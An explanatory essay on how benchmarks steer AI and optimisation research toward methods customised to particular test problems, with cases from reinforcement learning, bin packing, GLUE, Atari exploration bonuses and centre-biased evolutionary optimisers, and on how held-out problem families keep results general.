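# How benchmarks steer research toward customised methods, and how to keep results general

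## What does it mean for a method to be customised to a benchmark?

In artificial intelligence and neighbouring fields, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. A method is a procedure that produces solutions, such as a learning algorithm, a program that solves scheduling problems, or the design of an AI agent (a system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps). Most researchers care little about the benchmark problems themselves and use them as a stand-in for a wider range of problems, the *target distribution*. This works only while higher benchmark scores go with better performance on the rest of that range. That can stop being true when designers build knowledge of the benchmark's particular problems into the method. A method customised in this way can score very well, but its score is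 then a poor guide to how it performs on other problems.

Modern benchmarks date from the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded years of AI research that fell short of its promises and wanted a way to tell whether the field was progressing. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency settled on concrete problems, public data for building solutions, and scoring on data that the builders had not seen. A typical benchmark today has a learning problem (what to predict), a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early example, the problem is to name the digit in a small grey image of handwriting, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard it as solved. Under the rules Hardt (2025) describes in *The Emerging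 Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, "anything goes on the training set", and the test set is used to rank the results.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) counts environments as well as inputs among the things a benchmark can contain, so a benchmark can use a video game or a working copy of a website instead of labelled images. The important property here is how much the problems have in common. A *problem family* is a group of problems that share a structure a method could exploit, such as one game, one website or one type of scheduling problem. Many benchmarks cover a single family.

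### What a held-out test measures

Suppose an engineer wants an agent that books flights. She collects 1,000 booking requests for one airline's website and sets 200 aside. She *tunes* the agent on the other 800, which means she tries different prompts, tools and settings and keeps whatever scores best. At the end, she runs the agent once on the 200 requests she set aside.

The average over those 200 requests estimates what she wants to know, which is the average the agent would reach over an endless supply of similar requests. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which the estimate is sound: the test data are independent of the system under test, they are independent samples from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, the score supports conclusions about how systems compare, and even about which design choices help. But these conclusions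 hold, in their words, "on this learning problem and in comparison to the competitors". Broader conclusions need further assumptions about how the benchmark relates to other problems.

Such a test guards against *data overfitting*, which means fitting the particular examples so closely that performance on fresh examples of the same problem gets worse. In an extreme case, an agent that had memorised the right answers to the 800 requests would look perfect in development but do very badly on the other 200.

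### The car that does not need to learn

A method can also be overfitted even when the solutions it produces pass every test of this kind. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues drew this distinction in their 2011 paper *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. In data overfitting, the function that the learning algorithm produced fails to generalise. In what they call *environment overfitting*, the learning algorithm itself fails to generalise, because its designers have customised it so closely to the evaluation environment that it does poorly in other environments for which they intended it. The more general term is *method overfitting*.

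Their example is Mountain Car, a small task that researchers have used for decades. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the slope ahead, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. In the version that *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) describes, the program receives the car's position and velocity, pushes left or right at each step, and loses one point per step until the car reaches the top or 200 steps have passed. A learning algorithm starts without knowing what to do, and it can't learn anything useful from the score until it reaches the goal by chance.

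A designer who knows the task can skip all that. The rule in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving, and to pick a direction at random when it stands still. Alternatively, the designer can compute a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) straight from the simulator. The 2023 paper does this to get a baseline for its learners. It divides position and velocity into 1,000 bins each and applies value iteration, a planning procedure that uses the known rules of the simulation to work out how good each combination is. The resulting policy is close to optimal and involves no learning. *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem*, a 2026 conference paper, derived an exact optimal control mathematically, 36 years after the task appeared. The control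 is quite simple, and modern learning agents still fall well short of it.

On a Mountain Car leaderboard, a program with the best policy already built in outperforms every competitor that has to learn one, as Whiteson and colleagues point out. Running new trials doesn't change this, because the stored policy works equally well on every run. But the program is worthless as a learning algorithm, because it would apply the same policy in any other environment.

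Realistic cases are milder than that program, which no one would publish as an advance in learning. A designer chooses how the algorithm represents the car's state, what values it starts from and how fast it updates them, and each choice can build in a little knowledge of Mountain Car. Whiteson and colleagues think the danger is greater in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction from fixed datasets. A public simulator supplies unlimited fresh data, which removes the worry about data overfitting, but it also lets designers try unlimited variants until the algorithm has hardly anything left to learn about the evaluation. With a small fixed dataset, the designer stays unsure what distribution the data came from, which gives some protection.

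The older term "method overfitting" comes from a dispute about bin packing, the problem of fitting items of given sizes into as few bins as possible. Emanuel Falkenauer had published five open benchmark problems. Gent (1998), in *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems*, solved all five by hand or with very simple rules of thumb, some of which led to programs up to 10,000 times faster than Falkenauer's, and concluded that the benchmark was too easy. Falkenauer replied in *On method overfitting* (1998) that concentrating on a particular set of benchmark problems easily leads to publications of limited general use. The one-sentence summary of Gent's answer, *A Response to "On method overfitting"* (1999), reads: "If special-purpose methods can be overfitted to benchmarks, so can general methods." Gent makes a good point, because a method that looks general, with no explicit reference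 to the benchmark, can still have settings that were chosen using it.

### Fitting and overfitting

Whiteson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of customisation. *Fitting* customises a method to the target distribution at the expense of problems outside it, which they consider always desirable. *Overfitting* customises a method to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution, which they consider always undesirable. Which of the two has happened depends on what the method is for, so you can't tell from the code alone.

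A formula from Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, makes the dependence explicit. The average performance of a method π over a set of problems M is

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over the problems μ in M, E[R(π, μ)] is the method's expected score on problem μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that problem. A benchmark fixes one set of weights and the target distribution has another. Overfitting raises the average under the benchmark's weights and lowers it under the target's.

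Suppose one flight-booking agent has shortcuts for a single airline's website built in, such as the address of the search page and the position of the date field. It completes 95% of requests on that site and 20% on each of nine others. A second agent works out each page from scratch and completes 70% on each of the ten. The first agent scores higher on a benchmark made from the one site. But for a travel agency that spreads its bookings evenly over the ten sites, the first agent would complete an average of 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 20 = 27.5% of requests, against 70% for the second. The first agent is therefore overfitted for the travel agency, but well fitted for the airline's own service desk, which uses only that site and would complete fewer requests with the second agent.

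At the extreme, the target contains a single environment that the designer fully knows. Whiteson and colleagues note that learning is then unnecessary and planning methods can solve the problem. If the only goal were to get that car up that hill, the stored policy would be the right answer.

One method can be better than another over a wide range of realistic problems, so it is worth asking whether a method that does well on a benchmark is better in this general sense. The "no free lunch" theorems are usually cited for the opposing view, that all success comes from specialisation, because they show that under certain distributions no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Hernández-Orallo replies that the theorems apply only if problems can be shuffled without changing their probability, so that a problem and its opposite are equally likely, and that real problems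 are nothing like that.

### Why unseen examples are not enough

The engineer's 200 held-back requests would have caught an agent that memorised answers, but not the shortcuts, which work on new requests as well as old ones because every request goes to the same website. All three statistical conditions hold, and the resulting 95% is accurate for that site. The test includes no other sites, which could have revealed a difference between the two agents' strengths.

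Chollet distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, a system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered, from *developer-aware generalisation*, its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered. An ordinary test set measures the system-centric kind and does not account for what the developer built in beforehand. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Developers who know the type of puzzle can work out a general solution and write it as code, in which case it is the developers who have passed the test. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov, saying that the research team won with the help of a powerful machine.

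To expose a customised method, a test needs a *hidden problem family*, meaning one that the method's developers have not seen. Adding more tasks is not enough if the developers know them all in advance. New levels of a familiar video game are not enough either, since Chollet counts them as new samples from a known distribution.

### How much must differ, and for which claim

The more general a method is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from what its developers had to work with. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to agent benchmarks, distinguishing four levels of generality.

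| Level | Claim about the agent | What to hold out | For an agent that books flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | It does one task under fixed conditions | Ordinary samples | New requests on the same, unchanged website |
| Task-specific | It does one task even when conditions change | Shifted samples | Bookings after the website has changed its layout |
| Domain-general | It does any task in one domain, such as the web | Whole tasks | Flight booking itself, for an agent developed on other web tasks |
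| General-purpose | It works across domains | Whole domains | A robotics task, for an agent developed on the web |

Testing on shifted samples instead of ordinary ones already catches some customisation. Kapoor and colleagues remark that an agent that books flights today but breaks when the airline moves a button is not much use, and a test on the old layout would not reveal the problem. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks, mostly on copies of well-known kinds of website, can be read as domain-general, meaning that it tests general skill on the web. Kapoor and colleagues would have liked its held-out set to contain new sites and new tasks, such as booking a plane or a train. An agent would then have to book a flight without any code written for that purpose.

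Kapoor and colleagues are unsure whether general-purpose benchmarks are needed, since a collection of domain-general ones might be enough. *Ready For General Agents?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, takes the need more seriously. It says there is still no framework that can run the same agent across many environments without forcing it to use a particular interface.

The scheme makes benchmark builders responsible for preventing shortcuts, because closing them off once is much easier than inspecting every agent for them. Builders must also state which level the benchmark is for, but often they don't. For the journal version of *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), the team sorted 33 agent benchmarks by level. Most lacked a suitable held-out set, and in many cases the team had to guess the intended level from how the benchmark's paper presented it. Without a stated level,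 a reader cannot tell from a high score whether an agent is fitted to the intended level or overfitted.

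## How does a benchmark steer researchers who are not trying to game it?

Designers who overfit a method to a benchmark usually don't mean to. Whiteson and colleagues say the bias in real research is "typically implicit and unintentional", though they analyse evaluation as if every designer cared only about the score, to find test procedures that nobody could exploit. Some of the bias arises while one designer works on one method, and some only when a whole field has used the same benchmark for years.

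### What a designer learns by running the benchmark

Someone developing a learning algorithm for Mountain Car has to choose its settings before running it, including the learning rate, which controls how fast the algorithm updates its estimates. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, count each combination of settings as a separate algorithm, so even a very simple method is a large collection of algorithms. Researchers usually try some of these on each test problem and report the one that does best. They call this procedure "well-intentioned", but object that it hides how much effort went into finding good settings and how badly the chosen version may do on similar problems.

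The designer chooses settings using what she learns from repeated runs in the simulator. If she chose a learning rate of 0.5 because 0.25 and 1.0 did worse on Mountain Car, that value partly reflects Mountain Car, even though it doesn't look specific to the task.

Fitting settings to one environment does particular damage in reinforcement learning, where researchers typically want a program to collect good rewards while it is still learning. To do that, the program has to explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently. Fitted settings reduce the need to explore, so the test no longer measures that skill. On a new problem, someone has to search for settings again, and the program collects poor rewards in the meantime.

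Some useful kinds of generality also don't improve scores on a benchmark with a single environment. The 2011 paper by Whiteson and colleagues describes a program that spreads a fixed amount of memory over the range of values it may observe. One version works out the range as it runs, and in a simpler version the designer sets it in advance. In a fixed environment the designer can find the range by trial and error, so the adaptive version has no advantage and the simpler one does as well or better. A researcher who compares the two on that benchmark could reasonably drop the adaptive one.

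### How much of the best score carries over: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, to show what happens when a designer picks the best of many variants. Suppose she tries 100 variants of a method on a benchmark that covers one problem family. Each variant's score S, measured from the score of the average variant, is the sum of two parts:

S = G + F.

G is the general part, which the variant keeps on every problem family, and F is the family-specific part, which it has only on this one. G and F are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and G has variance 1 and F has variance 4. The 100 variants are also independent of each other. The benchmark is large enough to measure S without error, so luck with particular test examples plays no role.

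The variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 5 and a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant therefore scores about 2.51 × 2.24 ≈ 5.6 above average.

To see how much of this is general, note that someone who knows only S should estimate G as S multiplied by G's share of the variance:

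E[G | S] = 1/(1 + 4) × S = S/5.

For the winner, that is about 1.1. On a new family, its family-specific part is different and averages zero, so its expected score there is also 1.1. The other 4.5 points are real on the original family and would recur on any number of new examples from it, but they don't carry over to a new family.

Suppose the benchmark averages the score over eight independent families. The general part, G, is the same in all eight, while the family-specific parts partly cancel out, and their mean has variance 4/8 = 0.5. The averaged score then has variance 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.22, so the best of 100 variants scores about 3.1. G accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the variance, so about 2.0 of the winner's 3.1 carries over to a ninth family. The winner scores lower on the benchmark than before but is nearly twice as far above average on new problems.

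| Variants tried | Families averaged | Winner's score | Part that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 8 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Among 10,000 variants, the largest draw lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. By the same calculation, a hundred times more searching on one family gains less than spreading the original search over eight families.

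Under this model's assumption that G and F are independent, tuning on the benchmark never makes the method worse on other problems. That assumption is often wrong. For example, a flight-booking agent with one site's page addresses built in does well on that site partly because its designers left out the code for reading unfamiliar pages. If the correlation between G and F is −0.5, the covariance of G with S is 1 − 1 = 0, and the winner is on average no better than any other variant on a new family. If the correlation is more negative, the winner is worse than average, and picking the top scorer is overfitting in the strict sense.

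The other assumptions are also generous, though they matter less. Real variants resemble each other, so 100 of them amount to fewer than 100 independent tries. The eight families have to be truly different, because eight airline websites built with the same software would count for little more than one. But 100 is a modest number of variants. In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues tried 3,024 configurations of each type of agent, one for every combination of five settings, and kept the best. They guarded against overfitting by tuning on 25 sampled environments and testing on 100 others.

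### Problems and methods that select each other

A research community also selects methods through what it publishes. Hooker (1995) made this argument in *Testing Heuristics* about algorithms that search for good solutions to hard problems, such as scheduling, mostly without guaranteeing the best one.

A test problem generally enters the literature in a paper that presents a new algorithm, and the paper would probably not have been published if the algorithm had done badly on most of its problems. The problems that accumulate are therefore ones that existing algorithms are good at. Once a field accepts these problems as standard, a new algorithm with different strengths looks weak. Its inventor is less likely to consider it a success, and journals are less likely to publish it. As Hooker points out, the choice of problems then begins to shape which algorithms researchers design.

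Hooker stresses that this casts no doubt on anyone's integrity. Asking every developer for a plain version of their program with all-purpose settings would not help, because someone has to choose those settings, and no developer will deliberately choose ones that do poorly on the accepted problems.

A new approach also has to compete with programs that have been improved for years. In linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, the established simplex programs were the product of decades of work. Interior-point methods, a rival approach, arrived shortly before the simplex programs improved rapidly. Hooker cites a suggestion by Lustig, Marsten and Shanno that researchers might have judged interior-point methods too unpromising to pursue if they had arrived a couple of years later.

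It is unclear how often this happens. Hooker reasons from how publication works and does not count the good algorithms lost. Such a count would be hard to get because abandoned methods seldom leave a record. Hooker also admits that the description is "a bit stark to make a point", which is that researchers should replace races between algorithms with controlled experiments. The argument about methods seems to me more widely applicable than the one about problems, because it requires only a standard benchmark and a habit of publishing winners. The latter applies mainly where the people who propose a method also supply the problems.

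### The bin-packing dispute

That was the situation in bin packing. In 1996 Falkenauer introduced a set of test problems along with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidate solutions from earlier ones. Five of the problems were still open when Gent's first paper came out in October 1997. Working by hand or with his simple rules, Gent found packings for four of them that were better than those conjectured to be optimal, and he proved the conjecture correct for the fifth.

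Gent's result is narrow but hard to dispute. If someone can solve a problem by hand, a good score on it is no evidence that anyone needs a genetic algorithm. Much later, *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) recommended that the people who maintain a benchmark for models of how atoms behave should be separate from the people who develop those models. Gent's case also supports this recommendation.

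Falkenauer replied in September 1998 with *On method overfitting*. He agreed that benchmark problems should be hard, but considered it even more important that methods be useful for more than beating one benchmark. His warning that work on one set of problems may do little for practical ones is sound, and Whiteson and colleagues believe he was the first to identify the problem. It is weaker as an answer to Gent, whose packings were a test of the benchmark and serve that purpose even if the rules behind them are useless elsewhere. The objection also applies to Falkenauer's own genetic algorithm, whose success on these problems would show equally little about its wider usefulness.

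Gent argued more generally, in a three-page response in April 1999, that general methods can be overfitted too. His response establishes that this can happen, but not that it had happened to Falkenauer's algorithm. Showing that would require running the algorithm on problems that had played no part in its design. Gent's references include a 1993 paper by Holte, which found that very simple rules do well on most of the datasets then in common use for classification, so machine learning had a similar problem. According to Whiteson and colleagues, Gent also suggested new and expanded benchmarks as a defence.

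Researchers still use Falkenauer's problems. One class consists of 80 "triplet" problems, in which every bin of an optimal packing holds exactly three items. *Solution of Bin Packing Instances in Falkenauer T Class* (2025) presents an algorithm that solves all 80 in 1.18 seconds by exploiting this structure. In the paper's worked example, 60 items have to fill 20 bins of capacity 1,000. The algorithm begins by fixing the largest item in each bin. The bin with the item of size 475 then has 525 left, and only five pairs of the remaining items fill it exactly. Listing the pairs that fit each bin reduces the task to a small matching problem.

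The paper concludes that these problems are "not so hard", which is what Gent had said about the other five. But the algorithm works only where one can list the acceptable triplets in advance, so it is the kind of method Falkenauer warned about. An earlier method, which also does well on other classes of problem, had already found the best packing for all 80.

Falkenauer's concern about practical problems also still applies. *Benchmarking that Matters* (2025) points out that academic test suites in optimisation often contain problems that were each chosen to test one aspect of an algorithm. An average over such a suite means little, because the problems weren't chosen to be representative and industrial problems are unlikely to come from the same distribution.

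### Tricks that later teams inherit

In machine learning, knowledge of a benchmark also passes from one team to the next. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Benchmark Lottery* how newcomers copy earlier winners' settings and code, and sometimes start from their trained models.

One example is GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks with a combined score. Researchers discovered that a model does much better on two of the tasks if it first trains on a third, and this became common practice. They made more discoveries like this, and people began to speak of "standard GLUE tricks". A new method that can't use these tricks starts at a disadvantage, even if it would do best on a benchmark that no one had worked on yet. A designer who has hardly tuned anything on GLUE can still end up with a customised method by building on one that other people tuned.

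Dehghani and colleagues also discuss whether so much reuse makes the test set less reliable. In theory, designers who have seen enough earlier scores can produce a high score that means nothing. Studies of popular datasets found this to be less of a problem than the theory suggests. These findings ease the concern about overfitting to the data, but not the concern about the tricks, which also work on new examples.

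### Who decides which tasks count

The choice of tasks can determine which model wins. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, averages the scores on eight tasks. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked more than 55 strong models using different subsets of these tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three places.

They found the same in other fields. On a benchmark of 19 vision tasks, the ranking on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On Long Range Arena, which compares eleven neural networks designed for long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any task and made the top three on only one. Leaving out one task moved it to second place, and leaving out a different one moved it to third.

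Some of this reshuffling may be trivial, because a tiny difference on one task can swap the places of strong models with nearly equal scores. It is more worrying if the choice of tasks favours a whole type of method. By Dehghani and colleagues' count, seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to judge how two or more pieces of text relate to each other, for instance whether one follows from the other. This suits Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when they read the texts together. Reading them together often takes too much computation to use at scale, and an advantage from it may have little to do with how well the model represents language. Dehghani and colleagues argue that with other, equally plausible tasks, researchers might have put more work into alternatives such as convolutional networks.

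Reviewers help keep a benchmark in use, because they often object that a paper did not test on a particular dataset or did not beat the best result on it. Authors learn that it is safer to use the benchmark reviewers expect. Dehghani and colleagues found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models had used GLUE.

Having no standard benchmark is not obviously better. Freiesleben and Zezulka, drawing on work by Koch and colleagues, note that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its quirks, but that when there are several, researchers can pick the ones on which their own models look best. Dehghani and colleagues found this second problem in research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. Papers in that field split the same datasets in different ways and use different measures of success,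 and in one case changing the measure reversed the ranking of the same methods. Research on Atari video games has a shared set of games but no agreed procedure, and some teams tuned one group of settings for all the games while others tuned separately for each game.

### Narrow benchmarks with general names

GLUE covers a handful of English-language tasks, but its name stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and its creators presented it as a step towards general-purpose language technology. This makes the score of a method customised to GLUE more likely to mislead people. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to this kind of presentation. They argue that a dataset is always specific and finite, so it can't stand for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" as a whole.

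If a benchmark measured a general ability, one would expect its makers to have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions and narrowed down the 30 proposals they received largely on practical grounds, such as licences, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. The last criterion removes problems that existing methods already handle well, so existing methods still influence which problems survive, but in the opposite direction to the selection Hooker described.

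ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, has a similar history. One of its creators later described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". The team took its categories almost wholesale from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English words built for other purposes. The categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images whose origin researchers could trace came from the United States, and only about 1% each came from China and India.

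When a benchmark has a general name, people can easily treat a higher score as progress in the whole field, and this affects what they work on. Raji and colleagues give the early example of chess in the 1960s, when AI researchers concentrated on searching deep trees of possible moves because that won games, and neglected other problems and approaches. The name also affects what people claim. When Microsoft's language model DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE consisted of eight tasks: four on question answering, two on whether one statement follows from another, one on the senses of words and one on which expressions refer to the same thing.

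Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope, and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors or removing one component of a system at a time. They do not think adding more tasks would make a benchmark general. *BenCSSmark* (2026), which presents a benchmark for the social sciences, also warns that benchmarks narrow what researchers consider relevant, but is more optimistic about expanding them. It proposes labelling the material by features such as discipline and time period, and continuing to add new datasets.

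I find the criticism of the names convincing, but the examples don't rule out a narrow benchmark leading researchers to a general method. Raji and colleagues themselves say that the rise of deep learning would have been impossible without ImageNet, and that GLUE provided the first effective demonstration of BERT, an influential early Transformer model. Deep learning and BERT both proved useful far beyond those benchmarks, which researchers could learn only by trying them on other problems.

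## How much of a benchmark gain survives on other problems?

Several teams have re-tested well-known methods on new problems. Some gains disappeared and others stayed almost as large, depending largely on how the new problems differed from the old ones. The re-tests from before 2025 cover methods that are now mostly outdated, but they were designed carefully enough to suggest why a gain was lost.

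### Exploration bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration in reinforcement learning because its first reward comes so late. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a golden key. The simplest way to explore, called *ε-greedy*, is to usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one. DQN, a well-known early agent that explored this way, scored zero after 200 million frames of play.

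Researchers responded with exploration bonuses. The program learns from a combined reward,

r = r_ext + β · r_int,

where r_ext is the game's own reward, r_int is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and β sets the weight of the bonus. In the *pseudo-count* version, r_int is 1/√N, where N estimates how often the program has been in a similar situation. A situation with a count of 1 earns a bonus of 1, and one with a count of 100 earns 0.1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reported that an agent with this bonus had seen 15 rooms of the game after 50 million frames, against two without it, and called the result "a strong indicator of the usefulness of pseudo-counts for exploration".

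Scores on the game then rose from 6,600 points in 2016 to 400,000 in 2019. But the teams used different learning algorithms and different amounts of play. The pseudo-count result took 100 million frames, while RND, a later bonus that rewards situations a neural network predicts badly, used 1.97 billion.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by attaching each bonus to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and giving every agent 200 million frames and five runs. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary, and then tried them on other games. On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy, although the newer ones did no better than pseudo-counts. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. The exception seems to be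 Montezuma's Revenge, since the paper lists only five other hard games. On Gravitar, one of those five, ε-greedy was clearly better.

The fuller version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), covers 60 games. The bonuses helped on a few and hurt by about as much on others. Some of the scores after 50 million frames show how wide the range was:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND |
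|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 4.6 | 62.0 |
| Elevator Action | 55,982 | 0 | 66,996 |

Methods that scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge tended to score lower on the wider set of games. Only NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and uses no exploration bonus, improved on ε-greedy overall. It did worse than most of the bonus methods on Montezuma's Revenge, so a researcher choosing by that game alone would have rejected it.

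Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games to test whether the bonuses had failed elsewhere only because their settings suited Montezuma's Revenge. Both bonuses still did far better than ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge, and scores rose on the five tuning games, but neither did better on easy games outside those five. This suggests that the customisation lay more in the bonuses' design than in their settings. Even when play was extended to a billion frames, the only gain on the hard games was RND's on Montezuma's Revenge.

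These experiments test the bonuses as components, not the full published agents. RND's inventors had combined it with other techniques that were critical to its final score, and the 2019 comparison left those out. Rainbow may also already provide some of a bonus's benefit, because it replays rare but important experiences more often. Bonuses had helped weaker learning algorithms, so part of the gain that failed to carry over was an improvement on an older algorithm. Ali Taïga and colleagues raise this possibility, and find it disappointing that the benefit did not last once the underlying agent improved.

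### Algorithms designed to generalise

Some methods are explicitly designed to generalise. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared two of them with plain algorithms on six simulated control tasks, including Mountain Car.

Each task came in three versions. The default version has fixed physics. In the random version, properties such as the car's mass and engine force change with every attempt, within a range around the default. In the extreme version, they fall outside that range. The team chose the ranges so that a program trained on the default would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

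The plain algorithms were A2C and PPO, both standard at the time, and the two specialised schemes, EPOpt and RL², each run on top of one of them. EPOpt makes attempts in many sampled environments and learns only from the worst attempts, to produce a policy that works everywhere. RL² gives the program a memory so that it can work out the physics of its current environment as it goes. EPOpt's inventors had tried it on two simulated walking robots, and RL²'s inventors had tried theirs on mazes and small decision problems.

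The table gives average success rates over the six tasks. "Outside the training range" combines the three cases where test conditions did not overlap with training conditions.

| Algorithm | Default physics | Random physics | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
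| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones, which slightly overstates the results in the table. Training A2C or PPO on varied physics was enough to make them fairly reliable under similar variations, but EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO in all three columns and had the best result of all on random physics. Its advantage came from three tasks in which the program chooses the strength of a force instead of picking from a short list of actions. Two of these involved walking robots, the kind of task on which EPOpt's inventors had tested it. On the other three tasks, it generalised worse than plain PPO. EPOpt's gain therefore survived only with PPO and on tasks like the original ones.

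RL² mostly failed to learn even the default tasks within the 15,000 attempts that every algorithm received, so the experiment shows that RL² is hard to train but gives little evidence about how well it generalises once trained. The type of neural network it needs may be part of the reason, since plain PPO's success rate on the default tasks fell from 78% to 27% when it used a similar network. RL² with A2C learned well on only one task, balancing a pendulum, where it succeeded almost 100% of the time on random physics and 82% of the time on physics outside the training range.

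### Optimisers that look in the middle

In evolutionary computation, programs search for the minimum of a function by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. Many of the field's standard test functions have their minimum at zero in every coordinate, which is also the centre of the search region. An optimiser biased towards the centre will find such a minimum with little searching.

Jakub Kůdela of Brno University of Technology drew attention to this flaw in a 2022 article, *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*. Kůdela's 2023 follow-up, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested 90 published methods by running each on 13 functions of 30 variables, then shifting every function by 10% of its range and running the method again. For a function with a range from −100 to 100, this means replacing f(x) with f(x +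 s), where s is 20 in every coordinate. The shift doesn't change the function's shape, so a method that really searches should do about equally well both times.

Kůdela divides the error on each function after the move by the error before it, then takes the geometric mean of the 13 ratios. A mean above 10 counts as centre bias. The mean is 0.97 for Differential Evolution, a method from 1997, and about 74,000 for the Runge Kutta Optimizer, from 2021.

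The bias can reverse a comparison between methods. On the standard Rastrigin function, the Runge Kutta Optimizer has an error of 0.00000001, the smallest value Kůdela records, against 10.8 for LSHADE, a strong older method. After the minimum is moved, the Runge Kutta Optimizer's error is 29.9 and LSHADE's is 11.0. One of the 13 functions already has its minimum far from the centre, and on it LSHADE is well ahead even before the move, with an error of 164 against 4,190.

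By this measure, 47 of the 90 methods had a centre bias. The earliest of these dates from 2012, and the overwhelming majority of the newest methods are biased. The biased methods include the Grey Wolf Optimizer of 2014, which has thousands of citations. Basic versions of older methods, such as genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation, passed.

Kůdela took the 90 methods from two collections of code, not a random sample, so the count of 47 may not represent the field. The ratio also exaggerates differences between tiny errors. On the simplest function, the Runge Kutta Optimizer's error rose from 0.00000001 to 0.0000013, a ratio of 130, although both runs solved the problem for practical purposes. A few methods barely exceed the threshold, such as the Jaya Algorithm at 11.9, while the Arithmetic Optimization Algorithm has a ratio of 10 billion. Passing the check is weak evidence of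 generality, because it rules out only one way of exploiting the test functions.

The field had already been warned. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) called minima near the centre one of the most typical sources of bias and moving them a popular remedy. According to Kůdela, researchers kept using the Grey Wolf Optimizer in comparisons after a 2019 paper exposed its defect. An overview by Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) still lists inadequate benchmarking and overfitting to specific problems among the field's main difficulties.

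### Rankings that held on fresh data

The best-known evidence that a test set can stay reliable after years of reuse comes from image classification. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, and made it as similar as possible to the original. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, but newer models, which scored higher on the old test set, lost less. If overfitting to the old test images explained their higher scores, they should have lost more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models were brittle, so that even very small differences between the old and new images caused errors.

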